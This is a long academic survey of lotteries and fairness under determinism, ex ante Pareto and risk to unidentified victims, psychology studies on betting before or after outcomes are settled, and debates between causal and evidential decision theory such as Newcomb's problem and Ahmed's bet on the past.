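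This could be a problem for many real lotteries. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's account to argue that a lottery would sometimes be fairer than a cut-off score when institutions turn algorithmic predictions into decisions. An institution that took this advice would probably use a pseudo-random number generator, whose seed would fix the winners before the draw. A hospital might equally open an envelope containing a name that somebody drew the week before.

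Whether these methods are fair depends partly on what a lottery is for. Following David Wasserman, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two views. The first is that a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, which the envelope and the generator both do if nobody can predict or rig the result. The second is that a lottery is fair because it gives everyone an equal share of something valuable, a chance of the kidney. They acknowledge that on the second view a genuine chance might contribute more to fairness than a merely epistemic one.

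The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks that nearly all lotteries are merely epistemic, because a fair coin's objective chance of landing heads is almost certainly 0 or 1. In *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances* (2017), he argues that such lotteries still make things fairer. If neither patient knows whose name is in the envelope, it is rational for them to value their prospects equally, so the hospital has given them equal shares of something worth having. In *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries* (2023), he adds that the lottery also makes a material difference to who gets what.

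This argument makes fairness depend on ignorance, which Otsuka admits is somewhat paradoxical. If a doctor already knows which patient is fated to live, losing that knowledge would make things fairer. But Otsuka thinks taking a pill to forget would be self-defeating, because valuing something rationally means judging it by the best evidence available, and the pill would destroy that evidence.

*Lotteries and Probability Theory* reaches a similar position with a different argument. It compares four conceptions of probability and concludes that only the logical one, which concerns how strongly evidence supports a claim, can explain what lotteries contribute to decisions. On that conception, people can have equal probabilities of winning a lottery whose outcome is already determined, since the evidence may support each person's winning equally.

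Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that equal probabilities are not enough, because we should also be able to tell losers truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. Suppose a hospital chooses between two fifty-year-olds by comparing the random numbers that once decided where each of them went to university. With a better number, the loser would probably have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person. A coin tossed this morning is better, since a slightly different flick would have let the same person win. Spiekermann accepts that this can be true even if physics is deterministic. The result in last week's envelope could also easily have gone the other way, so it seems to matter less whether a result is already settled than how much else would have had to be different.

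Even someone who thinks genuine chances matter has to say when people must have them. Once a coin has landed, one person's chance of the prize is 1 and the other's is 0. Critics have therefore asked whether someone who wants equal chances should keep tossing new coins before handing over the prize. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, cites Epstein and Segal's reply that we should compare people's prospects only at some relevant time, so one fair toss is enough. This seems right, and it means that a coin that has landed but is still covered can settle the matter as fairly as one still in the air, provided the toss was fair.

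In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal rejects the idea that fairness applies to the distribution of prospects and risks. If only outcomes can be fair or unfair, a lottery may still prevent favouritism, but it does not matter whether its chances are genuine. People who think it matters can still maximise expected utility by counting "losing after a fair chance" and "losing without one" as different results.

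### Harming someone nobody can identify

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She must give both boys the same medicine, and there are two to choose from. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second would leave one boy with full sight and the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight. Suppose that the outcome of the second medicine is already settled, because the boy who would have full sight is the one with a certain gene. Exactly one of them has the gene, but there is no time to test for it.

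| | Adam has the gene | Bill has the gene | Expected utility for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unequal medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The unequal medicine gives both boys better prospects, so a widely accepted principle called ex ante Pareto implies that Teresa should choose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve disagree. They assume that Teresa rightly gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew which boy had the gene, she would choose the equal medicine for the other boy's sake. She already knows what she would choose with full information, so they conclude that she should choose it now.

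The reasoning resembles that of Savage's businessman, who should buy the property because he would buy it whoever won the election. This reasoning depends on giving extra weight to the worse off. Someone who just adds up utilities would choose the unequal medicine in both columns, because 1.65 is more than 1.6. Teresa might also choose the unequal medicine if she thought that having an equal chance made up for much of the unfairness to the boy who lost.

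The argument has no effect when a choice affects only one person. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want him to have the unequal medicine if he had the gene and the equal one if he did not. Since full information would not lead her to choose the same medicine in both cases, she can go by his expected utility, as a bettor does with a covered coin.

Frick thinks we should judge risks to other people by each person's prospects. In Steuwer's account, the argument starts with one person. Suppose a disease will make someone limp for two months, and a vaccine would prevent this but has a one in four million chance of killing them. It is reasonable to give this person the vaccine. It is also reasonable to give it to a second person in the same position, and a third, since treating one person takes nothing away from anyone else. Eventually forty million people have had it and about ten have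 probably died, but it never became wrong to offer the next person something in their interest.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reply that the people in this series may not be in the same position. If an undetected gene makes the vaccine lethal, vaccination was never in the carriers' interest. A guardian who agreed to it on a carrier's behalf did so out of ignorance, and would have refused knowing all the facts.

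A person's prospects also depend on how we describe them. Adam's expected utility with the unequal medicine is 0.825, but the expected utility of "the boy without the gene", who is one of the two boys, is 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that ex ante Pareto is not completely defined, because such descriptions give different answers. Frick uses descriptions that allow us to identify people. Steuwer objects that a name adds nothing morally important. If a leader has to justify a decision to the person it will kill, "the person with the gene" already picks out someone who is certain to die.

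Steuwer concludes that the kind of risk matters, and illustrates this with two disasters adapted from Otsuka. In both, a government can save millions only by releasing a hazard over either Florida, where a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. In the first, the victim in California will be the only person there with a particular genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In the second, an indeterministic roulette wheel will select the victim.

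| | Victim settled but unknown | Victim undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Frick | California | California |
| Steuwer | Florida | California |
| Otsuka | Florida | Florida |

Frick treats both the gene case and the wheel case as forty million tiny risks, at least if it is too hard to find the victim in advance. Otsuka thinks the certainty that somebody will die is enough to outweigh the loss of a leg. Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about the gene, because one existing person faces certain death, but not about the wheel. Before the wheel spins, nobody faces more than a one in forty million chance of dying, and even full knowledge of the present would not give any guardian a reason to object.

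Steuwer has a good argument against giving a victim who has not yet been selected the same complaint as a known one. Suppose that everyone in California will lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of dying. The probability of at least one death is about 63% across the state, but only about 1% in a county of 450,000 people. Under a view that weighs the complaint of whoever might die, it could be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for every county to use it, although each person would face the same risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has consequences just as hard to accept, and recommends considering the eventual victims instead.

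Steuwer's positive case for treating settled victims differently is weaker. It relies on a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived the usual missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have flown one-way missions to certain death and the other half would not have flown. The base rejected the plan, although it would have doubled the survival rate. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes lacked the fuel to return. But a pilot about to board a plane would then have a 50% probability of surviving instead of 25%, and it is hard to believe he would ask for the usual mission. The original plan may seem worse mainly because the commanders would have to order particular men to their deaths.

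Determinism creates a further difficulty because, if it leaves no chances except 0 and 1, the roulette wheel's victim is as doomed as the person with the gene. Steuwer answers, like List and Pivato, that chances belong to levels of description, and that morality concerns the level of people and their actions. At that level, the past does not determine who will die in next year's traffic accidents. But genes do not obviously belong to that level. If we may mention a gene that nobody has tested for, we need a reason not to mention the molecules that will decide where the roulette ball lands. The obvious reason is that people could test for the gene but could never measure the molecules well enough, which makes the distinction depend on what people can find out.

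Steuwer accepts that the choice between two vaccines with the same death rate may depend on whether the deaths come from random mutations or from an undetected gene. A parent who was choosing for one child and knew only the death rate would have no reason to prefer either vaccine.

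## How people bet on outcomes already settled

Someone who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer betting on a die before it is thrown to betting afterwards, while the result is still hidden. Psychologists have found that people often prefer one, though not always the same one. Their experiments keep the odds the same and vary whether the event has happened yet. This differs from varying whether the result is determined, since in a deterministic world the past fixes the result before the throw.

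### Guessing before or after the throw

In 1970 the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder gave undergraduates ten pennies each to bet on a die. Some guessed and bet before they rolled it. Others rolled first and bet while the die was still out of sight. *Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Relative Ignorance* (Robinson, Rowley and colleagues, 2006) reports that the median bet was five pennies before the roll and three after it. The students who guessed beforehand were also more confident. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, a feeling that the guess might influence a die that has not yet landed.

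In the three studies reported in *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, Brun and Teigen (1990) asked people about guessing the fall of a die, the sex of a child and the winner of a match. Most preferred to guess before the event, even when another person threw the die or the question was the sex of a child, which they could hardly hope to influence. A belief that they could influence the outcome therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Most agreed that predictions were more exciting, and that a wrong guess was more uncomfortable if the event had already happened.

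Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found the same preference with share prices. They offered people a choice between two bets, each paying $5 for a correct guess. One was on whether a randomly chosen stock would go up or down tomorrow, and the other was on whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without looking at a newspaper. Of 184 people, 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Heath and Tversky suggest that people feel less competent when they don't know something they could have known. Unlike a guess about tomorrow, a guess about yesterday may also be wrong as soon as it is made.

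The finding seemed secure enough for Guttel and Harel (2008) to recommend, in *Uncertainty Revisited*, that lawmakers use it. For example, if people dislike betting on settled facts, a tax office might deter more cheating by deciding before the returns arrive whom to audit.

### Betting on what one knows

Heath and Tversky explain the preference for betting on future events with a more general "competence hypothesis". When two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject they feel they know about. An expert who wins can take the credit, and one who loses can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gets no credit for winning and looks ignorant if they lose.

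One test used 23 students who knew a lot about either football or politics and little about the other. They predicted the results of football games and of state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and gave a probability for each prediction. They then ranked sets of three bets that were equally probable by their own estimates: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject, and one on drawing a winning chip from a box. On average they ranked the strong subject first, the chip second and the weak subject last. A dislike of unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urn, can't explain this ranking, because the chip was the only bet with a known probability.

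The students were overconfident, especially about their strong subject. Bets on it would have won 60% of the time, against 69% for the chips, so choosing it over the chips would have cost them about 13% of their expected winnings. (Heath and Tversky put the loss at 15%.)

People also preferred to bet on familiar subjects when they thought they would probably lose. Another 108 students predicted events such as the next Oscar winner. When they gave a prediction less than a 50% chance of being right, they preferred betting on it to betting on an equally probable lottery 61% of the time if they felt they knew the subject, but only 36% of the time if they did not.

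In a last experiment, 68 Stanford students priced tickets that could pay $15. Half of them priced a ticket that paid if more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates had campus housing, and the other half priced the opposite ticket. They did the same for a less familiar university in Las Vegas, with a cutoff of 70%.

| University | Median price for "more than" | Median price for the opposite | Total |
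|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $7.50 | $10 | $17.50 |
| Las Vegas | $3 | $7 | $10 |

Each pair of tickets pays $15 in total. If these prices measured credence, the two credences would add up to 1.17 for Stanford and 0.67 for Las Vegas, when they should add up to 1. Different students priced the two sides, so no single student was necessarily incoherent. But over twelve such pairs of questions, students paid an average of $7.12 for familiar bets and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for the traditional method of measuring credences by betting prices, because what someone will pay seems to depend on how they feel about the subject as well as on how probable they think the result is.

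### Real dice and identical pens

In the earlier studies, many of the people who preferred to guess before the throw had only imagined throwing a die. *Guessing imagined and live chance events* (Robinson, Pendle and colleagues, 2009) compared imagined dice with real ones. With an imagined die, most of the 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults also said they would rather guess before the throw.

The preference reversed with a real die. In *Guessing Chance Events*, by Rowley, McColgan and colleagues, participants played two practice games, guessing before the throw in one and after it in the other, and then chose which to play again. Children aged five to eight preferred to guess after the throw, and the five- and six-year-olds did so whether they or the experimenter threw the die. Two groups of 15- to 17-year-olds, 139 people in all, and 17 adult students also preferred to guess afterwards.

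Seventeen adults is a small sample. Imagination also can't explain all the earlier results, because Rothbart and Snyder's students rolled a real die and still bet more before the roll than after it. But each of those students bet in only one version of the game, whereas the later participants tried both before choosing. People may also like guessing at one time and be willing to stake more money at another.

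Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011), in *Agency Affects Adults', But Not Children's, Guessing Preferences*, used a game with five pens that looked identical but had different colours of ink. Someone picked a pen and drew a circle behind a screen, where nobody could see it. Adults who guessed the colour won a chocolate, and children aged about five or six won a sticker. Each player practised guessing before the pick and after the drawing, then chose when to guess.

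| Who picked the pen and drew | Adults who guessed before | Adults who guessed after | Children who guessed before | Children who guessed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 79 | 45 | 7 | 16 |
| The experimenter | 27 | 38 | 5 | 24 |

Adults preferred to guess first if they were going to pick the pen themselves. When the experimenter picked it, slightly more guessed afterwards than before (38 to 27), but that difference could easily be due to chance. So the game did not confirm that adults prefer to guess after the event. In another version, the experimenter picked the pen and the player drew the circle, and 16 of 29 adults guessed afterwards. This suggests that picking the pen was what led adults to guess first, though 29 people are too few to be sure.

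### Four explanations

A feeling of control doesn't explain why people would rather guess tomorrow's share price than yesterday's, but it might explain why they prefer to guess before picking a pen. Someone who says "red" first may feel that they can then pick the red one, even though all the pens look alike. Harris and colleagues reject this explanation because people who threw real dice themselves did not prefer to guess first. But picking a pen is more deliberate than throwing a die, so it could produce a stronger feeling of control.

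Harris and colleagues think adults feel foolish if they are wrong about a colour they picked themselves. This fits the discomfort that Brun and Teigen's participants reported. But players wrote their guesses privately and did not have to reveal them, so they would have felt foolish mainly in their own eyes. When the experimenter picked the pen, players lost both responsibility for the colour and any feeling of control over it, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

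People may also suspect that somebody else knows the answer. In 2002 Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin found that people bet more when nobody knew the probability of winning than when the experimenter knew it. The screens in the pens game were meant to remove this worry, but Harris and colleagues suspect that a few players still thought the experimenter could tell the pens apart, which would have made guessing afterwards less attractive. In the share-price bet, anyone with a newspaper knew yesterday's result. Nobody could use that knowledge against bettors, who were free to guess "up" or "down", but it may still have made them feel ignorant.

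The last explanation is that people think the future is open. This belief could lead to either preference. Someone might like to guess first because no result exists yet to make the guess wrong. But adults who played with real dice tended to say the opposite, that they felt uneasy guessing a result that did not exist. A better test would be to tell half the players that a computer had fixed the whole series of throws before they arrived. If they still preferred to guess before seeing a throw begin, a belief in an open future would not explain it.

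### Children who have to prepare for both results

It is hard to say that anyone is wrong to prefer guessing before or after an outcome is settled, but Robinson, Rowley and colleagues gave children a task that has a right answer. A bag held ten orange and ten green blocks, and each block would fall through a door of its own colour. The child had to put out trays to catch the block that the experimenter took from the bag. Sometimes the child put out the trays before the experimenter took a block. At other times the experimenter had already taken one, looked at it and hidden it behind its door. Either way, the child needed two trays to be sure of catching the block.

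In a second task, children helped a man in a pet shop. They had to put food in two boxes when a pet was already in one of them, or warm two boxes when either of two kinds of baby pet might arrive. In the third task, they chose a picture of what the man knew. The right picture showed two boxes with "or" between them. The two versions of this task differed only in whether the pet "is" or "is going to be" in a box. The table shows how many children allowed for both possibilities.

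| Task | Age | Event still to come | Event over but result hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays for a block | 4–5 | 20 of 31 | 12 of 31 |
| Trays for a block | 5–6 | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Boxes for a pet | 5–6 | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Picture of what the man knew | 5–6 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Picture of what the man knew | 7–8 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Children were much better at allowing for both possibilities when the event was still to come, except for the younger children in the picture task, who rarely succeeded in either version. They often knew that there was another possibility. After the experimenter asked whether the block could go anywhere else, 23 of the 31 youngest children covered both doors for a hidden block, up from 12. The difference did not depend on children thinking that somebody else knew the answer. The experimenter knew where the block was, but in the pet shop tasks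 the experimenter only read out messages and seemed as ignorant as the child.

In *Imagining What Might Be*, Beck, McColgan and colleagues (2011) propose that children picture the hidden object in one place and then mistake the picture for knowledge. They tested this by making the object harder to picture. Of 61 five- and six-year-olds, 45 preferred to guess after the object was behind a door when they knew it was a pom-pom, but only 32, about half, did when they knew just that it was "something" from a box of assorted objects. In a second experiment, with mats instead of trays, 8 of 29 children always put out two mats for a hidden pom-pom, and 16 did so for a hidden "something". This is good evidence for the proposal, although hearing that the object is unknown may also remind children how little they know.

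Children can respond differently to the two situations without thinking about the difference. *Thinking about different types of uncertainty* (Beck, Robinson and Rowley, 2013) reports that children showed no sign of reflecting on their own uncertainty in either situation when researchers asked them directly to assess what they knew.

### Knowable and random events

Adults sort uncertain events by more than whether they have already happened. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* argues that people intuitively distinguish what psychologists call epistemic uncertainty, which concerns facts that someone could in principle know, from aleatory uncertainty, which concerns outcomes that seem a matter of chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Somebody could in principle have known whether bin Laden was there. Whether the raid would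 succeed seemed more a matter of chance, but also depended on whether he was there. The labels describe how an event seems to someone, so a person can regard a football match as random even if the world is deterministic.

*Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) shows that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they think an event is more knowable and less random. One of the paper's studies used games in a basketball tournament. Because the teams were officially ranked, people largely agreed about which side the evidence favoured, but they disagreed about how knowable the results were.

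Two fans with the same information may therefore take opposite sides of the same bet. A fan who believes that a game is knowable, or even determined, has good reason to be more confident in the favourite only if they also know something about what determines the result.

*Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports a similar difference among investors. Those who think the stock market is more knowable are more likely to ask experts for guidance, and they respond more to the available information when deciding whether to invest. Given their beliefs, this makes sense for the same reason as paying for a look under the cup, but the guidance is worth its price only if the experts know something useful.

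Economists have tried to build such attitudes into their models. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum studied Ellsberg's paradox and report findings that conflict with several prominent models of ambiguity aversion. Their findings fit "source models", in which people can treat equally probable bets differently because the uncertainty comes from different sources.

### Preferences and good bets

A model of this kind may accurately predict what people will do without showing that they ought to do it. Someone who guesses before a die is thrown because it is more exciting loses nothing, and neither does someone who waits until it has landed because they find guessing easier then. Similar people seem to prefer one timing with imagined dice and the other with real dice, so a majority for either is weak evidence that it is the better choice. Philosophers who rely on what people would choose in imagined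 lotteries therefore have some reason to be careful.

If all they wanted was money, Heath and Tversky's football and politics experts should have bet on the chips. They could reasonably accept a lower expected payout for the pleasure of backing their own judgement, as people pay to watch a match. But they wrongly thought the two bets were equally likely to win, so they did not know how much money they were giving up for that pleasure.

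The children who used only one tray made a plainer mistake, because they could have used a second without losing anything. If orange and green are equally probable, one tray catches the block half the time and two trays always catch it, whether or not the experimenter has already hidden it.

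## Choosing when one's own choice is determined

In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix both how a coin lands and how someone bets on it. This usually doesn't affect how they should bet. Calling heads is no evidence that the coin under the cup shows heads, so the bettor can treat the coin as settled when choosing. But when the bet is about the facts that determine the choice, the choice is evidence about something the bettor can't affect. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about what to do with that evidence.

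### Evidence and effects

Evidential decision theory weighs each result of an act by its probability given that you perform the act, while causal decision theory weighs it by how likely the act is to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that both theories let the probabilities depend on the act, but the causal theory takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential.

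The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version with exact figures. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor, whom you are 99% confident was right, forecast your choice. The opaque box contains the million only if the forecast was that you would take it alone. Given each choice, you can expect

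one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An evidential theorist therefore takes one box. A causal theorist replies that the million is either in the opaque box or not, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw.

Lewis made this reasoning precise in *Causal decision theory* (1981) with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a full specification of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You are unsure which one is true, and you have no influence over which it is. In Newcomb's problem there are two. On one, taking the opaque box alone would bring you nothing and taking both would bring $1,000. On the other, the amounts are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The value of an act A is

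U(A) = C(K₁)u(A, K₁) + C(K₂)u(A, K₂) + …,

where C(K₁) is your credence in the first hypothesis and u(A, K₁) is the value of what A would bring about if that hypothesis were true. Dependency hypotheses do the same job as Savage's states. An evidential theorist would replace C(K₁) with your credence in K₁ given that you do A.

### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that, given determinism, this difference refutes the causal theory. Suppose you are certain that determinism is true and must either raise your hand or lower it. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that you lower it. Each movement commits you to a bet on P.

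| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower your hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Nothing you do now affects the distant past or the laws, so P is as far outside your influence as the contents of the opaque box. If your credence in P is p, the causal theory gives

raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising your hand is worth $9 more than lowering it, whatever p is. But if you raise it, the past did not determine that you would lower it, so P is false and you lose $1. If you lower it, P is true and you win $1. You know all this beforehand. The causal theory therefore recommends an option that is sure to lose $1 when you could be sure of winning $1, and a bookmaker could take another $1 from you each time he repeated the offer, for as long as you followed the theory.

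The $10 comes from considering what would have happened if you had acted otherwise. Suppose you in fact lower your hand. On Lewis's account of such claims, if you had raised it, the past would have been the same until just beforehand, when a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws, would have occurred. For example, a neuron might have fired that in fact did not. P would still have been true, because it concerns only the distant past and the actual laws, so you would have won $10. Ahmed concludes that raising your hand amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will be broken.

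A causal theorist who takes both boxes even from an infallible predictor already accepts a smaller payout than people who take only one, and may wonder what this example adds. Ahmed answers that everyone who heard it, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand, including the causal theorists. He adds that many sensible people believe in determinism, while only an eccentric believes in infallible predictors.

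Another reply is that raising your hand does affect the distant past. Some philosophers define a cause as anything an agent could use to control something else, and on that definition your act might count as causing P to be false. Ahmed objects that, under determinism, every action would then cause each of its own past causes, and doubts that a definition with this result still describes causation.

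### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's companion case, you bet on whether certain deterministic regularities are the laws of nature. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, uses L for the proposition that they are. You are almost certain of L. One bet pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. Obviously you should bet on L.

The causal theory, combined with Lewis's small miracles, gives a different answer. Suppose L is true and you bet on it. If you had bet against it, a miracle would have made L false, and you would have won that bet too. Now suppose L is true and you bet against it. You lose, but if you had bet on L, a miracle would have made L false and you would still have lost. If you are 99% confident of L, and 50% confident that you will bet on it whether or not it is true, the possibilities are as follows.

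| What is actually the case | Credence | If you bet on L | If you bet against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you bet on it | 49.5% | Win | Win |
| L is true and you bet against it | 49.5% | Lose | Lose |
| L is false | 1% | Lose | Win |

The bet on L is worth 49.5 cents, and the bet against it is worth 50.5 cents. Under the theory, betting against L is therefore the better choice, even though you are 99% sure of L and cannot influence it.

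### Why the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory can handle both kinds of case if it values an act by supposing that you do it and working out the expected result. Such theories include evidential decision theory and nearly every published causal theory.

Elga uses two problems in which you can raise your hand or keep it down, and you think some deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. In the first, raising your hand affirms D, keeping it down denies D, and you care only about being right. You should surely raise it. In the second, H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that you raise your hand. You strongly want H to be true, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H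 in place of the million dollars, so a causal decision theorist should keep their hand down.

Write P↑ for probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P↓ for probabilities on the supposition that you do not.

1. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. So P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
2. Keeping your hand down is right in the second problem, however much you value H, only if raising it would not make H more probable. So P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
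3. If H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
4. Therefore P↑(D) ≤ P↓(not D). Affirming D is no more likely to be right than denying it, which contradicts the verdict on the first problem.

Elga also adapts an argument from the philosopher Toby Solomon. Causal theorists tell people to hold fixed whatever they cannot influence, which here includes both H and D. But if D keeps its present probability whichever act you suppose, the last inequality becomes C(D) ≤ 1 − C(D), so your credence in D can be at most one half. Anyone more confident than that in a deterministic theory cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed while comparing their options. Causal theorists therefore have to give something up. Elga, who is one of them, sees merit in several ways out and does not choose among them.

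In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) keeps the causal theory and rejects an assumption of the proof. Fusco treats laws as predictors and points out that the theory's advice can depend on which act you think you are likely to perform. On this view, a causal theorist need not start from the same credences when making causal suppositions in both problems.

### Whether there is anything to decide

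The quickest reply is that these cases are not decisions. Jordan Howard Sobel, writing about infallible predictors, argued that a consistent person must think only one of their acts is open, even if they can't tell which until they decide. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, likewise argues that a person deciding in a deterministic world is trying to estimate two values, one of which is undefined. If so, someone sure of determinism could never consistently deliberate, even about whether to carry an umbrella.

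*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) discusses a more limited version from Joyce. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can divide the possibilities into "rain" and "no rain", and neither state settles what they will do. In Betting on the Past, the payoffs depend on what determines the act, so each state in any adequate list also settles the act. Joyce calls working through such a list "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". He therefore rejects the case and leaves causal decision theory unchanged.

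Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about what determines your act should stop it from being a choice. They also describe a case with three acts and three states, where each state rules out one act. The first act is worth 100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. The other two acts are each worth 10 in both of the states that allow them. Every state leaves two acts available, so there is a choice to make even by Joyce's standard. But someone who is confident enough of the state that rules out the first act, and ignores what that state rules out, will choose the first act, which is worth nothing in either state that allows it.

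Kment has a simpler objection. Suppose you are nearly certain of determinism and must bet for or against it.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | Win $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | Lose $1,000,000 | Win $1 |

If there is nothing to decide under determinism, you should consider only the second column, and so risk a million dollars to win one dollar. Joyce might find a way to avoid this result, but it is a serious problem for the most natural extension of the reply.

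Deliberation seems to require some uncertainty about what one will do. A person who knows that they are going to lower their hand has nothing to decide. Uncertainty is not enough, though, since people can be unsure whether they will sneeze without deliberating about it. What they do must also depend on what they decide. Determinism is compatible with this, because the past may determine an act by determining that someone weighs the options and chooses it, as Kment suggests. So deliberation doesn't require more than one act to be physically possible. But if determinism is true, at least one of the options a person compares is incompatible with the past and the laws, and they still need a method for assessing it.

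### Leaving out impossible results

Sandgren and Williamson revise the causal theory so that you ignore any combination of act and state that you know would violate the laws, because it is futile to aim at it. You then redistribute your credence over the remaining states and calculate as before. In Betting on the Past, raising your hand can only lose $1 and lowering it can only win $1, so you should lower it. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, nothing rules out taking both boxes and finding the million, so all four combinations count and you should take both boxes.

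Ahmed anticipated a reply like this and argued that it abandons the causal theory, which requires people to consider what would happen if they acted otherwise, even in situations they know are not actual. Sandgren and Williamson answer that a causal theorist can first discard impossible results and then reason causally about the rest. They discard these results because nobody can lawfully bring them about, not because the act would be bad news. Newcomb's problem shows that these reasons differ, since they recommend taking both boxes there even though doing so is very bad news.

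But the restriction is too narrow. Kment imagines that a coin with a 60% chance of tails was tossed yesterday, and that you don't know the result. If you raise your hand, you win $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If you lower it, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning and losing are both lawfully possible whichever you do, so Kment argues that Sandgren and Williamson have nothing to discard and must recommend raising your hand, because that has more ways to win. But raising your hand guarantees that P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 40%. Lowering it guarantees that P is true, so you win with a probability of 60%.

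### Changing the counterfactuals

The restriction does not solve the case about laws either. In the later *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren try to make causal theorists bet sensibly on laws by tying claims about what would have happened more closely to the actual world. One of their proposals is to consider situations where the past and the laws are exactly as they actually are but you act differently. Such situations are impossible, but we may still be able to reason about them. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes the related suggestion that the laws may imply both that you will lower your hand and what would have happened if something had replaced that movement with the opposite one. This approach works less well for Betting on the Past, where raising your hand still gets you $10 if P and the laws are held fixed. Williamson and Sandgren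 therefore need their earlier restriction as well.

Cian Dorr rejects miracles. He holds that if you had raised your hand, the laws would have been the same and the exact microstate of the world would have been slightly different throughout the past. Elga notes that work on statistical mechanics, including Albert's and Loewer's, provides some motivation for theories of this kind. They are attractive partly because they fit what people say about ordinary cases. In an example of Dorr's that McNamara quotes, a philosopher of physics called Frank has spent a career defending a true deterministic law. On the miracle view, if anyone had even brought Frank some water during a debate, the law would have been false and Frank would have been wrong all along, which is hard to believe. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that a causal theory that uses Dorr's account gives the advice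 Ahmed wants.

It does so only for bets worded in the right way. Kment changes P to the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, would combine with the state the world was *actually* in yesterday to determine that you lower your hand. Dorr's account lets the past vary instead of the laws, so the laws would be the same whichever you did, and the new wording fixes which past state is in question. Your act therefore makes no difference to whether the new proposition is true. Raising your hand is again better whether that proposition is true or false, even though it is certain to lose.

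McNamara thinks that no single account of alternatives suits every conversation, and that people hold fixed the answers to whichever questions matter in the context. Whether L is a law matters to someone betting on it, so they should hold L fixed and bet that it is a law. McNamara keeps the formula of causal decision theory, changing only which counterfactuals go into it, and argues that the resulting theory also recommends lowering your hand in the original bet on the past. This is an attractive account of how people talk. But, as Elga points out about approaches of this kind, it is hard to say in general how a decision determines what to hold fixed, especially when the decision combines features of both bets. Without a rule for this, one could choose whichever context gives the answer one wants.

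### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment changes the theory more thoroughly, arguing that you should assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. If you are certain of determinism, assuming that raising your hand is compatible with the past and the laws amounts to assuming that you will raise it, so you should reason like an evidential theorist. If you are certain that the past and the laws leave both acts possible, the assumption adds no information, and you should reason like a causal theorist. If you are unsure, the value of the act is a weighted average of the two assessments.

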